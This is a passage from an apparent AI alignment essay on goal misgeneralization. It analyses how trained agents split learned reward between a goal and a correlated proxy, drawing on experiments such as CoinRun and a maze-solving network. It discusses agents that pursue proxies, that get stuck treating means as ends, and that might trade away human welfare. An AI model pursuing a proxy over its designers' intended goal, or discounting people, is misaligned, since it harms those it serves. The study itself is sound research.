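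Their proof that a linear network is unbiased needs a similar qualification. It measures bias by comparing the network's output before and after a change in one feature's availability, ignoring the output's overall size. In their approximation, a linear network can learn only one pattern, so the two outputs always match perfectly by this measure. Within that pattern, equally reliable features still follow the squared-scale rule.

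*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a linear model can rely more on a large proxy than on a smaller feature that always matches the label, even when the data contain many exceptions to the proxy. Each of the 1,000 training examples had a stable feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut that was ten times as large but matched the label only 90 percent of the time, and 298 features of random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data with the logistic loss, the model classified every training example correctly. Its accuracy fell below 40 percent on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

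The results differ because of the noise. The model used the shortcut for the 90 percent of examples where it worked and memorized the noise in the rest. The researchers prove that this solution has a smaller L2 norm than any that relies more on the stable feature, provided that the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise features and few enough exceptions. The linear model in Hermann and colleagues' experiment had no noise features to memorize. Examples that separate the goal from the proxy help a designer less if the robot can recognize the individual rooms where they occurred.

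To prevent this, Puli and colleagues changed the loss so that training favors similar scores on all examples instead of ever larger ones. One version is the penalty on squared outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed for gradient starvation. This penalty can't help when the coin is always in the corner, but on the photographs of birds it raised accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background from 70.8 to 80.5 percent, averaged over two runs.

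Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove that when this penalty is very strong, a linear model approaches the solution for squared error. That solution can still favor the shortcut, so growing scores don't fully explain the preference either. In their formula, random variation among examples acts much like a ridge penalty and weakens rarer features more.

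The learning rate also affects which feature a network uses. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on images of two digits. A dim digit always gave the label, and a brighter one agreed with it in 97.5 percent of training images. Networks trained at higher learning rates relied more on the dim digit, and other datasets showed the same trend. They attribute the effect partly to confident mistakes on examples where the features disagree. There are no such examples when the coin is always in the corner, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect a higher learning rate to help there.

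### Feature strength in theory

In theoretical work, the quantity that corresponds to scale often goes by the name of feature strength, but its definition varies. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, define it as the length of the vector that represents a feature in the input. They study a two-layer network whose hidden units cube their inputs. If the proxy agrees with the label in a fraction α of examples, the network learns it first when

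β_p³ (2α − 1) > β_g³

where β_p and β_g are the strengths of the proxy and the goal. After this early stage, the network has learned almost nothing about the goal.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a similar condition for networks that stay close to a linear approximation during training, but without the cubes:

β_p (2α − 1) > β_g

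They don't define strength, which they note earlier work had defined in several ways, and treat it as an unknown non-negative number. For the ordinary linear model, the first step of gradient descent from zero gives the squared condition s_p² (2α − 1) > s_g². If the proxy is 1.2 times as strong as the goal, the network learns the proxy first when it agrees with the label in more than 79 percent of examples under the cubic condition, 85 percent under the squared one and 92 percent under the one without powers.

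These thresholds don't necessarily conflict, because the three quantities may be different. If Fazla and Hashemi's "strength" means squared scale, their condition agrees exactly with the linear model. But they don't define strength, so it could mean scale raised to any power, and their condition can't test whether the square is correct. When the correlation is perfect, α is 1 and all three conditions imply only that the stronger feature grows faster at first, which doesn't determine its final share.

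### Measuring scale before training

The squared-scale rule can't explain a feature's share if that share is the only evidence for the feature's scale. Suppose a network gets 0.9 of its reward from the corner. Someone could conclude that the corner has three times the coin's scale, and then cite the rule to explain the 0.9. Some ratio of scales fits any positive shares. Salience estimates have the same weakness if they are fitted to the choices of trained maze agents and then used only to explain those choices.

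Most of these studies avoid the problem by setting a feature's difficulty or size in advance.

| Study | What makes a feature easier or stronger | Known before training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen, shapes and colors | Decodability from an untrained network | Yes | Perfect |
| Hermann and Lampinen, binary inputs | Computation required | Yes | Imperfect |
| Hermann and colleagues | Magnitude, area, computation required | Yes | Imperfect |
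| Puli and colleagues, linear model | Magnitude | Yes | Imperfect |
| Qiu and colleagues | Number of inputs in the parity | Yes | Imperfect |
| Barsbey and colleagues, two digits | Brightness | Yes | Imperfect |
| Deng and colleagues | Length of the feature's vector | Yes | Imperfect |
| Lim and colleagues | Alignment with what the network learns fastest | Partly | Imperfect |
| Fazla and Hashemi | Left undefined | No | Imperfect |

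Lim and colleagues come closest to a general measure. Their measure of availability uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a small training step on one input would change the network's output on another. A feature's availability is high when the labels it assigns to the training examples match the patterns the network would learn fastest under this kernel. When they enlarged a patch in the corner of digit images from one pixel to seven by seven, the patch's availability rose.

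For photographs, though, they identified the shortcut from the trained network's predictions before measuring its availability, so the high availability they found is weaker evidence. The measure also cannot distinguish the coin from the corner on the robot's training data. It depends only on the inputs and the labels a feature assigns to them, and the two features assign the same labels in every episode.

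Measuring the scales of the coin and the corner separately would require images of rooms with only one of them. For each image, a designer could compute the gradient of an untrained network's output with respect to its weights, and take the length of the change that each feature causes in the gradient as that feature's scale. In the simplest case, the coin and the corner change separate parts of the gradient, and both parts are zero in an empty room. If the network also stays close to its linear approximation, gradient descent divides the reward between the two features in proportion to the squares of those lengths. This prediction would fail if training substantially changed the network's internal features.

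This calculation doesn't require rewards for the new rooms. If a designer could reward the robot correctly in those rooms, she would do better to train it there. The measurement is more useful when she can construct the situations but can't judge them, as with computer code containing errors that the human evaluator misses.

Three features allow a test even when their scales are inferred from outcomes. Suppose color gets nine times the reward of shape when the two always match, and shape gets four times the reward of texture. If each share depends on a fixed power of scale, color should get 36 times the reward of texture. Finding the exponent requires a different test, such as doubling one feature's contrast. If its area stays fixed, its contribution relative to the other feature's should quadruple under L2 and double under L-infinity.

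Hermann and Lampinen used perfectly correlated features but did not train on color and texture together, and they measured how decodable each feature was instead of its share. Hermann and colleagues varied magnitude by known amounts, but their features were imperfectly correlated. Both studies support the prediction that the more available feature tends to dominate, but they do not test whether its share follows the square of its scale.

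## What does an agent with split weights do?

A robot with a 0.1 share of its reward weight on the coin and 0.9 on the corner takes every coin in some rooms and none in others, because its behavior depends on its options as well as its weights. It therefore does not necessarily spend a tenth of its effort on coins.

The five cases below begin after training, in rooms where the coin and the corner are in different places. Except where noted, the robot chooses the plan that earns the most learned reward. The contributions of the coin and the corner to that reward are both positive and add up to 1.

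### Time for both

If the robot has time for both and there is no penalty for moving, it takes the coin and visits the corner. It does this whether the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.001 and 0.999, because the coin and the corner each add to the total reward. A designer who tests the robot only in such rooms will see it fetch the coin every time, but will learn only one thing about the split, that the coin's contribution is positive.

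The size of the share starts to matter when each step carries a penalty. If the penalty is 0.02 per step, the coin is worth a detour of fewer than c_g / 0.02 steps, which is 25 steps at a share of 0.5 and 5 at a share of 0.1.

### Time for only one

If the robot has to choose between the coin and the corner, it goes to the corner every time, even when the corner's share of the weight is 0.51 and the coin's is 0.49. If the coin's share rises to 0.51, the robot takes the coin every time, so its choice switches abruptly at 0.5 even if the weights change gradually.

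With scales of 1 and 3 and weights that start at zero, gradient descent, Adam and an L1 penalty all give the corner the larger share, so the choice between them makes no difference here. At equal scales, gradient descent produces an exact tie, and the outcome depends on something trivial, such as the order in which the planner lists its options or a tiny difference in the starting weights.

### A robot that chooses with some randomness

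Suppose the robot instead chooses by the same kind of logistic rule that models of human preference use. The probability of taking the coin is then

1 / (1 + e^(β(c_p − c_g)))

where β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the robot picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the exact maximizer.

| Shares of coin and corner | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
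|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.08 | Below 0.0001 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.02 | Below 0.0001 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.27 | 0.007 | Below 0.0001 |

With shares of 0.1 and 0.9, the robot takes the coin with probability 0.31 at β = 1. A robot that places no value on the coin still takes it with probability 0.27, so nearly all of the coin-taking that looks like a second goal is noise, and most of it disappears at β = 5.

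The frequencies also don't determine the shares unless β is known, because they depend only on the product of β and the difference in contributions. A 0.31 probability of taking the coin fits shares of 0.1 and 0.9 at β = 1, but also shares of 0.42 and 0.58 at β = 5. Longer training on unanimous preferences has the same effect as raising β, because both contributions keep growing. Once their total reaches 5, a robot with β = 1 and shares of 0.1 and 0.9 takes the coin 2 percent of the time.

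### A coin that is closer

Suppose the episode ends when the robot reaches either object, and the robot discounts later rewards, so that a reward d steps away is worth 0.9^d times as much as an immediate one. With shares of 0.4 and 0.6, it takes the coin if

0.4 × 0.9^(distance to coin) > 0.6 × 0.9^(distance to corner)

The robot goes for the coin only if it is closer than the corner by more than log(1.5) / log(1/0.9) steps, or about 3.85, which means at least 4 whole steps. If the coin is 3 steps away and the corner 7, the coin is worth 0.292 and the corner 0.287, so the robot takes the coin. If the corner is only 6 steps away, it is worth 0.319, and the robot goes there instead.

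| Shares of coin and corner | Lead the coin needs at discount 0.9 | At discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 1 step | 4 steps |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 4 steps | 41 steps |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 11 steps | 110 steps |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 21 steps | 219 steps |

Over many rooms, a robot with shares of 0.4 and 0.6 would take some coins and some corners, even though it never chooses randomly. The proportion would depend on how the designer laid out the rooms. If she tested the robot only in small rooms, where the coin was never 4 steps closer than the corner, she would conclude that it ignores coins. A more patient robot with the same reward would ignore them in much larger rooms too.

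### A day to divide

Suppose the robot has a whole day in a building with many coins and many corners, and it can collect one coin or reach one corner per hour. An hour spent on coins earns 0.1 and an hour spent on corners earns 0.9, so the robot spends the entire day on corners. It would do the same if the weights were 0.49 for coins and 0.51 for corners.

A real division of effort appears when returns diminish, for instance because the robot visits the nearest objects first and each further one takes longer to reach. The reward is still a weighted sum of coins and corners, but the number collected grows more slowly than the time spent. If that number is proportional to the time raised to a power a between 0 and 1, the best plan divides the time in the ratio

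time on coins / time on corners = (c_g / c_p)^(1/(1 − a))

| Power a | Time on coins at shares 0.1 and 0.9 | At shares 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 38.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.9 | Almost none | 1.7% |
| 1 (steady rate) | None | None |

When the same power applies to both objects, the less valued one always gets a smaller fraction of the time than its share of the reward. At a = 0.5 and shares of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the robot spends only 1.2 percent of the day on coins, but it collects 11 percent of the coins it could have collected in a full day. It gives up only 0.6 percent of the corners to do this.

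Returns can also increase, as when the robot gets faster at a task with practice. If the number collected grows as the square of the time, half a day on each task yields a quarter of the maximum on both. That earns a reward of 0.25 however the weight is shared between the tasks, while a full day on the more valued task earns at least 0.5, so no pair of positive weights would make this robot divide its day evenly.

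### Compromises that no weights select

The last result is an example of a general limit on weighted sums. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents that keep a separate score for each objective instead of a single reward. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argue in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that combining the scores into one number is a fundamentally limited way to find such policies.

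*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three places. The first has only one mineral, the second has only another, and the third has both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third, perhaps because it partly satisfies two clients, even though no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum of the two quantities.

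The same can happen with coins and corners. Suppose three policies yield (10 coins, 0 corners), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Their scores are 10c_g, 10c_p and 4. Since c_g and c_p add up to 1, the larger of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the compromise, (4, 4), never scores highest. If the compromise yielded (6, 6), it would score highest whenever c_g was between 0.4 and 0.6. In a plot of coins against corners, a weighted sum can select a compromise only if it lies on or beyond the line between the two extremes.

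Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a problem in which a submarine loses a point for each step and finds more valuable treasure farther away. The problem has ten Pareto-optimal trade-offs between treasure and time, which lie on a curve that bends inward. They trained agents with 11 pairs of weights, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other, and together these agents found only the nearest and the farthest treasure. Based on the values they report for those two trips, the submarine should switch from the nearest treasure to the farthest when the weight on treasure passes about 0.30. At 0.3 it stops at the nearest, and at 0.4 it travels to the farthest, skipping the eight trade-offs in between.

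Other ways of combining scores can select a compromise. Multiplying them would rank (4, 4) first, with a product of 16 compared with 0 for either extreme. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a log-transformed product can in theory reach trade-offs that weighted sums miss. Shah and Jeewa tried the Chebyshev method, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. It found three of the ten trade-offs, while an algorithm that learns a set of trade-offs at once found nine. In a second test, where the agent collected three kinds of objects, weighted sums found more solutions than the Chebyshev method. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) points out that taking a weighted maximum still yields only one solution for each choice of weights. Its method instead keeps many candidate paths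 during the search.

An agent that aims for balance also needs to remember what it already has. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent maximizes the smaller of its two totals and can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should add (4, 4), for a minimum of 7. If it has (5, 0), it should add (0, 5), for a minimum of 5. An agent maximizing an equally weighted sum adds (4, 4) in both cases, because what it already has doesn't affect how much the next item adds to the sum.

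Randomizing between two extreme options can make up for missing a compromise. A coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) yields (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. When decisions repeat, the agent can also alternate. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example in which an agent can choose (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating between the first two gives a discounted total of about 15.8 on one objective and 14.2 on the other, while always choosing (1, 1) gives 10 on each.

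A robot that maximizes a weighted sum has no reason to adopt such a mixture, though a designer could impose one. The expected score of a random mixture is an average of its parts' scores, so it can't exceed the best of them. Roijers and colleagues show that for any fixed weights, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness. They add that randomizing may be unethical in some settings, such as choosing a patient's treatment.

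### When the proxy is a step toward the goal

In the training room, the agent got the coin by reaching the corner. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that mistakenly assign value to such a step for its own sake. They construct a case where even a small reward for the step leads to the worst possible result.

Their environment has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The common state gives a reward of 0. Choosing "move" there takes the agent to the second state, the instrumental goal, with a small probability ε at each step. The instrumental goal gives −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state, where it takes about 1/ε steps to reach the instrumental goal again. They measure success by the average true reward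 per step over the long run.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and M = 100, and the learned reward is correct except that the instrumental goal gives 5 instead of −1.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Wait in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

The agent stays at the instrumental goal forever, even though its learned reward is 20 times as high for the terminal goal. Moving on would earn 100 once, but the agent would then spend about 101 steps away from the instrumental goal and miss a reward of 5 on each. If the learned reward in the common state is 0, the agent stays when the instrumental goal's reward exceeds εM / (1 + ε). For ε = 0.01 that is M/101, so an error of about 1 percent of the goal's reward is enough to make the agent stay.

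Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this environment. They say that a learned reward conflates reward and value if it is a weighted average of a state's true reward and its value, apart from a change of units and an added constant. A state's value is the long-run reward it leads to. However small the weight on value, the agent ends up with an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof shows that M above 900 and ε below 1/30 are enough when that weight is at least 0.1.

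They argue that common ways of learning from preferences produce this kind of error because people judge an event partly by what they expect to follow. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to stay healthy. If people compare single steps and consider where each one leads, the standard method, given unlimited data, learns each state's value and treats it as reward. In the three-state environment with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01.

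The theorem covers only this environment, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. They expect similar failures where the agent can rarely revisit highly rewarding states but can often revisit states with little true reward that lead to them. They point to a 2018 experiment in which an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

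The equivalent for the robot is a corner that gives reward at every step instead of once per visit. Suppose a coin contributes 0.95 and each step in the corner contributes 0.05. The robot leaves the corner to fetch a coin if the trip takes fewer than 19 steps, and otherwise it stays. This difference would never have appeared in training episodes that ended at the corner, because the robot got each reward exactly once in those episodes.

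### What a positive weight protects

There is still a good argument that some weight on the goal is much better than none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent with limited resources whose reward leaves out some things its user cares about. Under certain conditions, optimizing that reward can make the user arbitrarily badly off, because the agent loses nothing by sacrificing what the reward omits. A positive weight on the coin gives the robot a reason not to sacrifice coins when it gains nothing in return.

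The split also sets an exchange rate, with one corner worth c_p / c_g coins. If the coin's share is 0.1 and the corner's is 0.9, the robot will give up fewer than 9 coins for one corner and is indifferent at 9. The training method affects this rate even when it doesn't affect the choice between one coin and one corner.

| Training from zero at scales 1 and 3 | Coin's share | Coins the robot would give up for one corner |
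|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.25 | 3 |
| Gradient descent | 0.1 | 9 |
| Two-layer diagonal network, weights starting at 0.001 | 0.007 | About 140 |
| L1 penalty | 0 | Any number |

The exchange rate limits how much the designer can lose. Let G and P be the numbers of coins and corners the robot chooses, and G* and P* the numbers under the plan that collects the most coins. Since the robot chose the plan with the higher learned reward, 0.1G + 0.9P is at least 0.1G* + 0.9P*, and therefore

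G* − G ≤ 9(P − P*)

In a building with 30 coins and one corner that gives reward once, the robot collects at most 9 fewer coins than it could have, so if all 30 were within reach, it gets at least 21. In a room with one coin and one corner, the same limit of 9 allows the robot to leave the only coin behind. If the corner gives reward at every step without end, P has no limit, and no number of coins guarantees that the robot will collect any. This is why the agent in the three-state environment can value its goal so highly and never reach it.

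The protection therefore depends on the proxy being scarce relative to the goal, given the exchange rate. It also requires the robot to compare plans accurately and count later rewards in full, since a robot that discounts them heavily may give up many distant coins for a nearby corner.

Some designers would want the robot never to give up a coin for any number of corners. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, observe that a single number cannot represent some preferences of this kind, which put one objective strictly ahead of another. Weights can imitate such a preference when the number of corners is limited. If a building has at most 50 corners, a robot that values a coin more than 50 corners will always put the coin first.

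The same question arises in the debate over whether a powerful AI that cared only slightly about people would spare them. Udell's hope for shard theory is that even a small fraction of such an agent's effort would be worth a great deal, which assumes that the agent would devote that fraction to people. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes that assumption. Keeping 8 billion people alive at 100 watts each would take 800 gigawatts, which is very little for a system that could harvest the energy of stars. But the page argues that the system would use the energy that way only if it preferred the result to everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts.

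Whether a small weight on the coin is enough for the robot to collect it depends on how quickly the returns from other uses of its energy diminish. Suppose collecting a coin takes one unit of energy and adds 0.1 to the reward. If each unit spent on corners always earns 0.9, the robot never collects the coin, however much energy it has. If N units spent on corners earn 0.9√N in total, each additional unit earns less than the one before, and the robot collects the coin once it has at least 21 units.

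Another page on the same site, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that an agent's preferences interfere with one another, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them. A linear model leaves out this interference, because the value of a coin doesn't depend on how many corners the robot has visited. The page adds that a phrase such as "people getting what they want" has many possible interpretations, most of which people would not choose. A positive weight applies only to the feature the robot has learned, so if its coin feature also responds to brass buttons and buttons are easier to get, the robot will collect those.

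## Do trained agents behave as a fixed split predicts?

If a trained agent behaves like a linear reward model, the same pair of contributions should explain its choices in every room, after allowing for the distances to the coin and the corner. Under the squared-scale rule, the agent's training history should determine those contributions. Experiments on agents in simple video games partly support both claims, but a detailed study of one agent found behavior that is hard to explain with a single pair of contributions.

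### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

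An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes by accident, so the researchers estimated how often a policy blind to the coin would collect it. The trained agents missed the coin less often than such a policy would, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. This fits the coin having a small positive share of the weight better than it having none, because an agent that gives the coin a small share will pick it up when the detour is short.

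However, each of these agents has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training, rather than a single reward with a single split. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. They were highest when the agent stood against the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to keep going right even though the critic's estimates were highest at the wall, so anyone who treated those estimates as the agent's reward would have predicted the wrong behavior.

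Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and randomizing more levels reduced it further. In the linear model, examples that separate the goal from the proxy also shift weight from the proxy to the goal. The speed of this shift depends on the strength of the penalty on the weights, which has no known equivalent in these agents, so the experiment supports only the direction of the effect.

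### A mouse that sometimes goes to the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

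The forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these agents, which was trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. The same group later published a fuller analysis as a paper with the same title (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters that sees the whole maze as an image.

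The corner was an imperfect proxy for this agent because, as a comment below the post points out, going to the 5-by-5 area does not by itself earn the reward. The mouse still had to find the cheese there, so training separated the cheese from the corner within those 25 squares but nowhere else. Agents trained with the cheese in a single square, or in a 2-by-2 area, never pursued it outside the top-right 5-by-5 area.

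Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these mazes, the cheese lies outside the training area, and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a point the researchers call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes.

Mixed behavior like this doesn't rule out a fixed split, because a robot with shares of 0.4 and 0.6 also takes some coins and leaves others, depending on the distances. But a fixed split does limit what the choice can depend on. Suppose the mouse values the cheese at c_g and the corner at c_p, and discounts rewards by a factor γ per step. Like the robot choosing between a near coin and a distant corner, it goes for the cheese when

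steps to corner − steps to cheese > log(c_p / c_g) / log(1/γ)

A longer walk to the cheese should therefore make the agent less likely to choose the cheese, an equal increase in the walk to the corner should make it more likely to do so, and nothing else should affect the choice.

Mini and colleagues tested how well various distances predict whether the mouse gets the cheese, using logistic regression.

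| Distance used for prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict that the mouse gets the cheese) | 71.4% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% |
| Decision square to top-right square, in steps | 70.9% |

The number of steps to the cheese helps predict what the agent does, as the inequality implies. The number of steps to the corner doesn't help on its own, although the inequality gives it equal importance. The best single predictor is how close the cheese is to the corner, which is not in the inequality.

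A regression on the first three of these distances predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, and the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of them was larger. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner cut the accuracy to 75.9 percent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one point. Turner and colleagues describe one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. If cheese had a fixed value, the mouse should have been more willing to make the shorter detour.

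Turner and colleagues expected the mouse to have two goals, getting cheese and reaching the corner, and at first treated behavior that fit neither as an exception. They later corrected this, writing that the mouse's goals are not "some combination" of the two. In some mazes it goes to neither place. The later paper concludes that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues, as shard theory would predict.

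### Objections to the regression

Readers of the post pointed out that the distances are strongly correlated with one another, which can lead a regression to give a variable a misleading coefficient, even one with the wrong sign. Two of the distances had a correlation of 0.886. A common measure of this problem exceeded 100 for two of the variables, and values above 4 are a warning.

Mini and colleagues responded by repeating the regression on 2,000 random divisions of the data and on 200 random subsets of the variables. The coefficients on their three chosen distances kept the same signs throughout. In all 13 agents they tested that were trained with other cheese regions, cheese was less attractive when it was farther from the corner and when it was more steps away. The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was less consistent. Its coefficient was zero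 in three of these agents and positive in one, and in a second set of 10,000 runs it sometimes had no predictive power.

The original post included a fourth variable, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right area. Its coefficient was positive, so the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the corner was farther away. This surprised Turner and colleagues, but one reader observed that it makes sense if the mouse avoids long walks. A fixed split also predicts a positive coefficient. Turner and colleagues later concluded that the variable was a statistical artifact, because its sign changed from one regression to another. The part of the inequality that concerns the corner therefore remains largely untested.

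The strongest result can also be explained with a fixed split. Suppose the mouse's proxy is closeness to the corner rather than arrival there, so that squares are worth more the nearer they are to it. Reaching cheese near the corner is then worth more in total than reaching cheese far away, because the value of closeness adds to the value of the cheese, and the mouse goes farther out of its way for it. Regressions on whether the mouse reached the cheese can't distinguish this from a mouse whose desire for cheese itself grows near the corner.

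### Changing the network's signals

Mini and colleagues also examined the network's activations. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids, called channels, each of which roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the high values followed the cheese when it moved. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation in one channel often drew the mouse to the matching spot in the maze.

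One reader asked whether such a channel represents a desire for cheese or only a belief about where the cheese is. If it is a belief, the mouse could value cheese equally everywhere but detect distant cheese poorly, so its values would only appear to depend on context. The experiments give some evidence against this explanation. Even when the researchers wrote the signal into the network themselves, the mouse was harder to draw to places far from its usual path to the corner. Later layers could still have weakened the signal.

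They also computed the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. For the corner, adding the corresponding difference drew the mouse there, but subtracting it had no effect. In a linear model, both raising and lowering a weight would have an effect. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese difference had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so these edits may change what the network detects rather than how much it values it.

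### Color against shape

Color and shape are easier to compare than a location and an object, because both are features of a single object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to seek a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which matched the original line in color but not in shape.

Brown and Young studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 298 agents, each a network with 4.8 million parameters, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a target object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents had a single target, while others trained on one target for 3 million steps and then on another. Some mazes contained a second object that gave no reward. The objects appeared in random places, so location could not serve as a proxy.

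The tests used 24 objects, made from four colors and six shapes, in all 276 possible pairs. The object scores described in the first section were 89.73 percent accurate, excluding near ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Training did not require such consistent preferences, since most agents had never had to choose between two objects that each shared a feature with their target.

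### Predicting values from training

The scores summarize an agent's behavior after the fact. Brown and Young also built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts the behavior from the sequence of targets alone. It represents an object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each color and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The value of the object is

v = φ · S w

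where w is a list of ten adjustable weights and S is a ten-by-ten saliency matrix. The diagonal entries of S act as the scales of the features. The other entries let training on one feature change the value of another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion.

The model assumes that an agent alone with its target reaches it with probability Π = e^v / (1 + e^v) and otherwise wanders until time runs out. It then simulates training by gradient ascent on

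J = Π + τ h(Π), with h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π)

The second term rewards unpredictable behavior and keeps the value from growing forever. The number τ sets its strength. By the chain rule, the slope of J with respect to the weights is a product of three factors:

dJ/dΠ = 1 + τ log((1 − Π)/Π) = 1 − τv

dΠ/dv = Π(1 − Π)

dv/dw = Sᵀφ

Here Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The first two factors are single numbers, so every update moves the weights in the direction Sᵀφ. Training stops when the slope is zero, which happens at v = 1/τ. The final weights are therefore w₀ + k Sᵀφ for some number k, where w₀ is the starting point. Requiring that φ · S w equal 1/τ determines k:

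w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · S w₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The double bars stand for ordinary length. This is the point nearest to w₀ among all the weights that give the target a value of 1/τ. Gradient descent on squared error similarly ends at the nearest perfect fit.

If S has no entries off its diagonal, only the target's own color and shape change. Write s_c and s_h for their scales, c_c and c_h for their contributions to the value, and v₀ for the target's value at the start. Multiplying each weight by its scale gives

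c_c = c_c(0) + (1/τ − v₀) s_c² / (s_c² + s_h²)

and the same for shape with s_h² on top. From a start at zero, this is the squared-scale rule with a total of 1/τ instead of 1.

### The fitted saliencies

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents: the 55 entries of S on or above its diagonal (the rest are zero), τ, and a common starting value for the weights. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a fully trained target a value of 1.43 and predicts that an agent alone with its target reaches it about 81 percent of the time.

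The strength of a feature, which corresponds to its squared scale, was 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for both rings and plus signs, and 3.5 for diamonds. Among the colors, it was 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, and 1.6 for black, which was also the color of the maze walls. With these strengths, the squared-scale rule without feature confusion gives color the following shares and shape the rest.

| Target | Cross | Plus | Ring | Diamond |
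|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Blue | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Black | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

According to the table, agents should prefer the cross to red, but red to the diamond. The trained agents behaved this way. One trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

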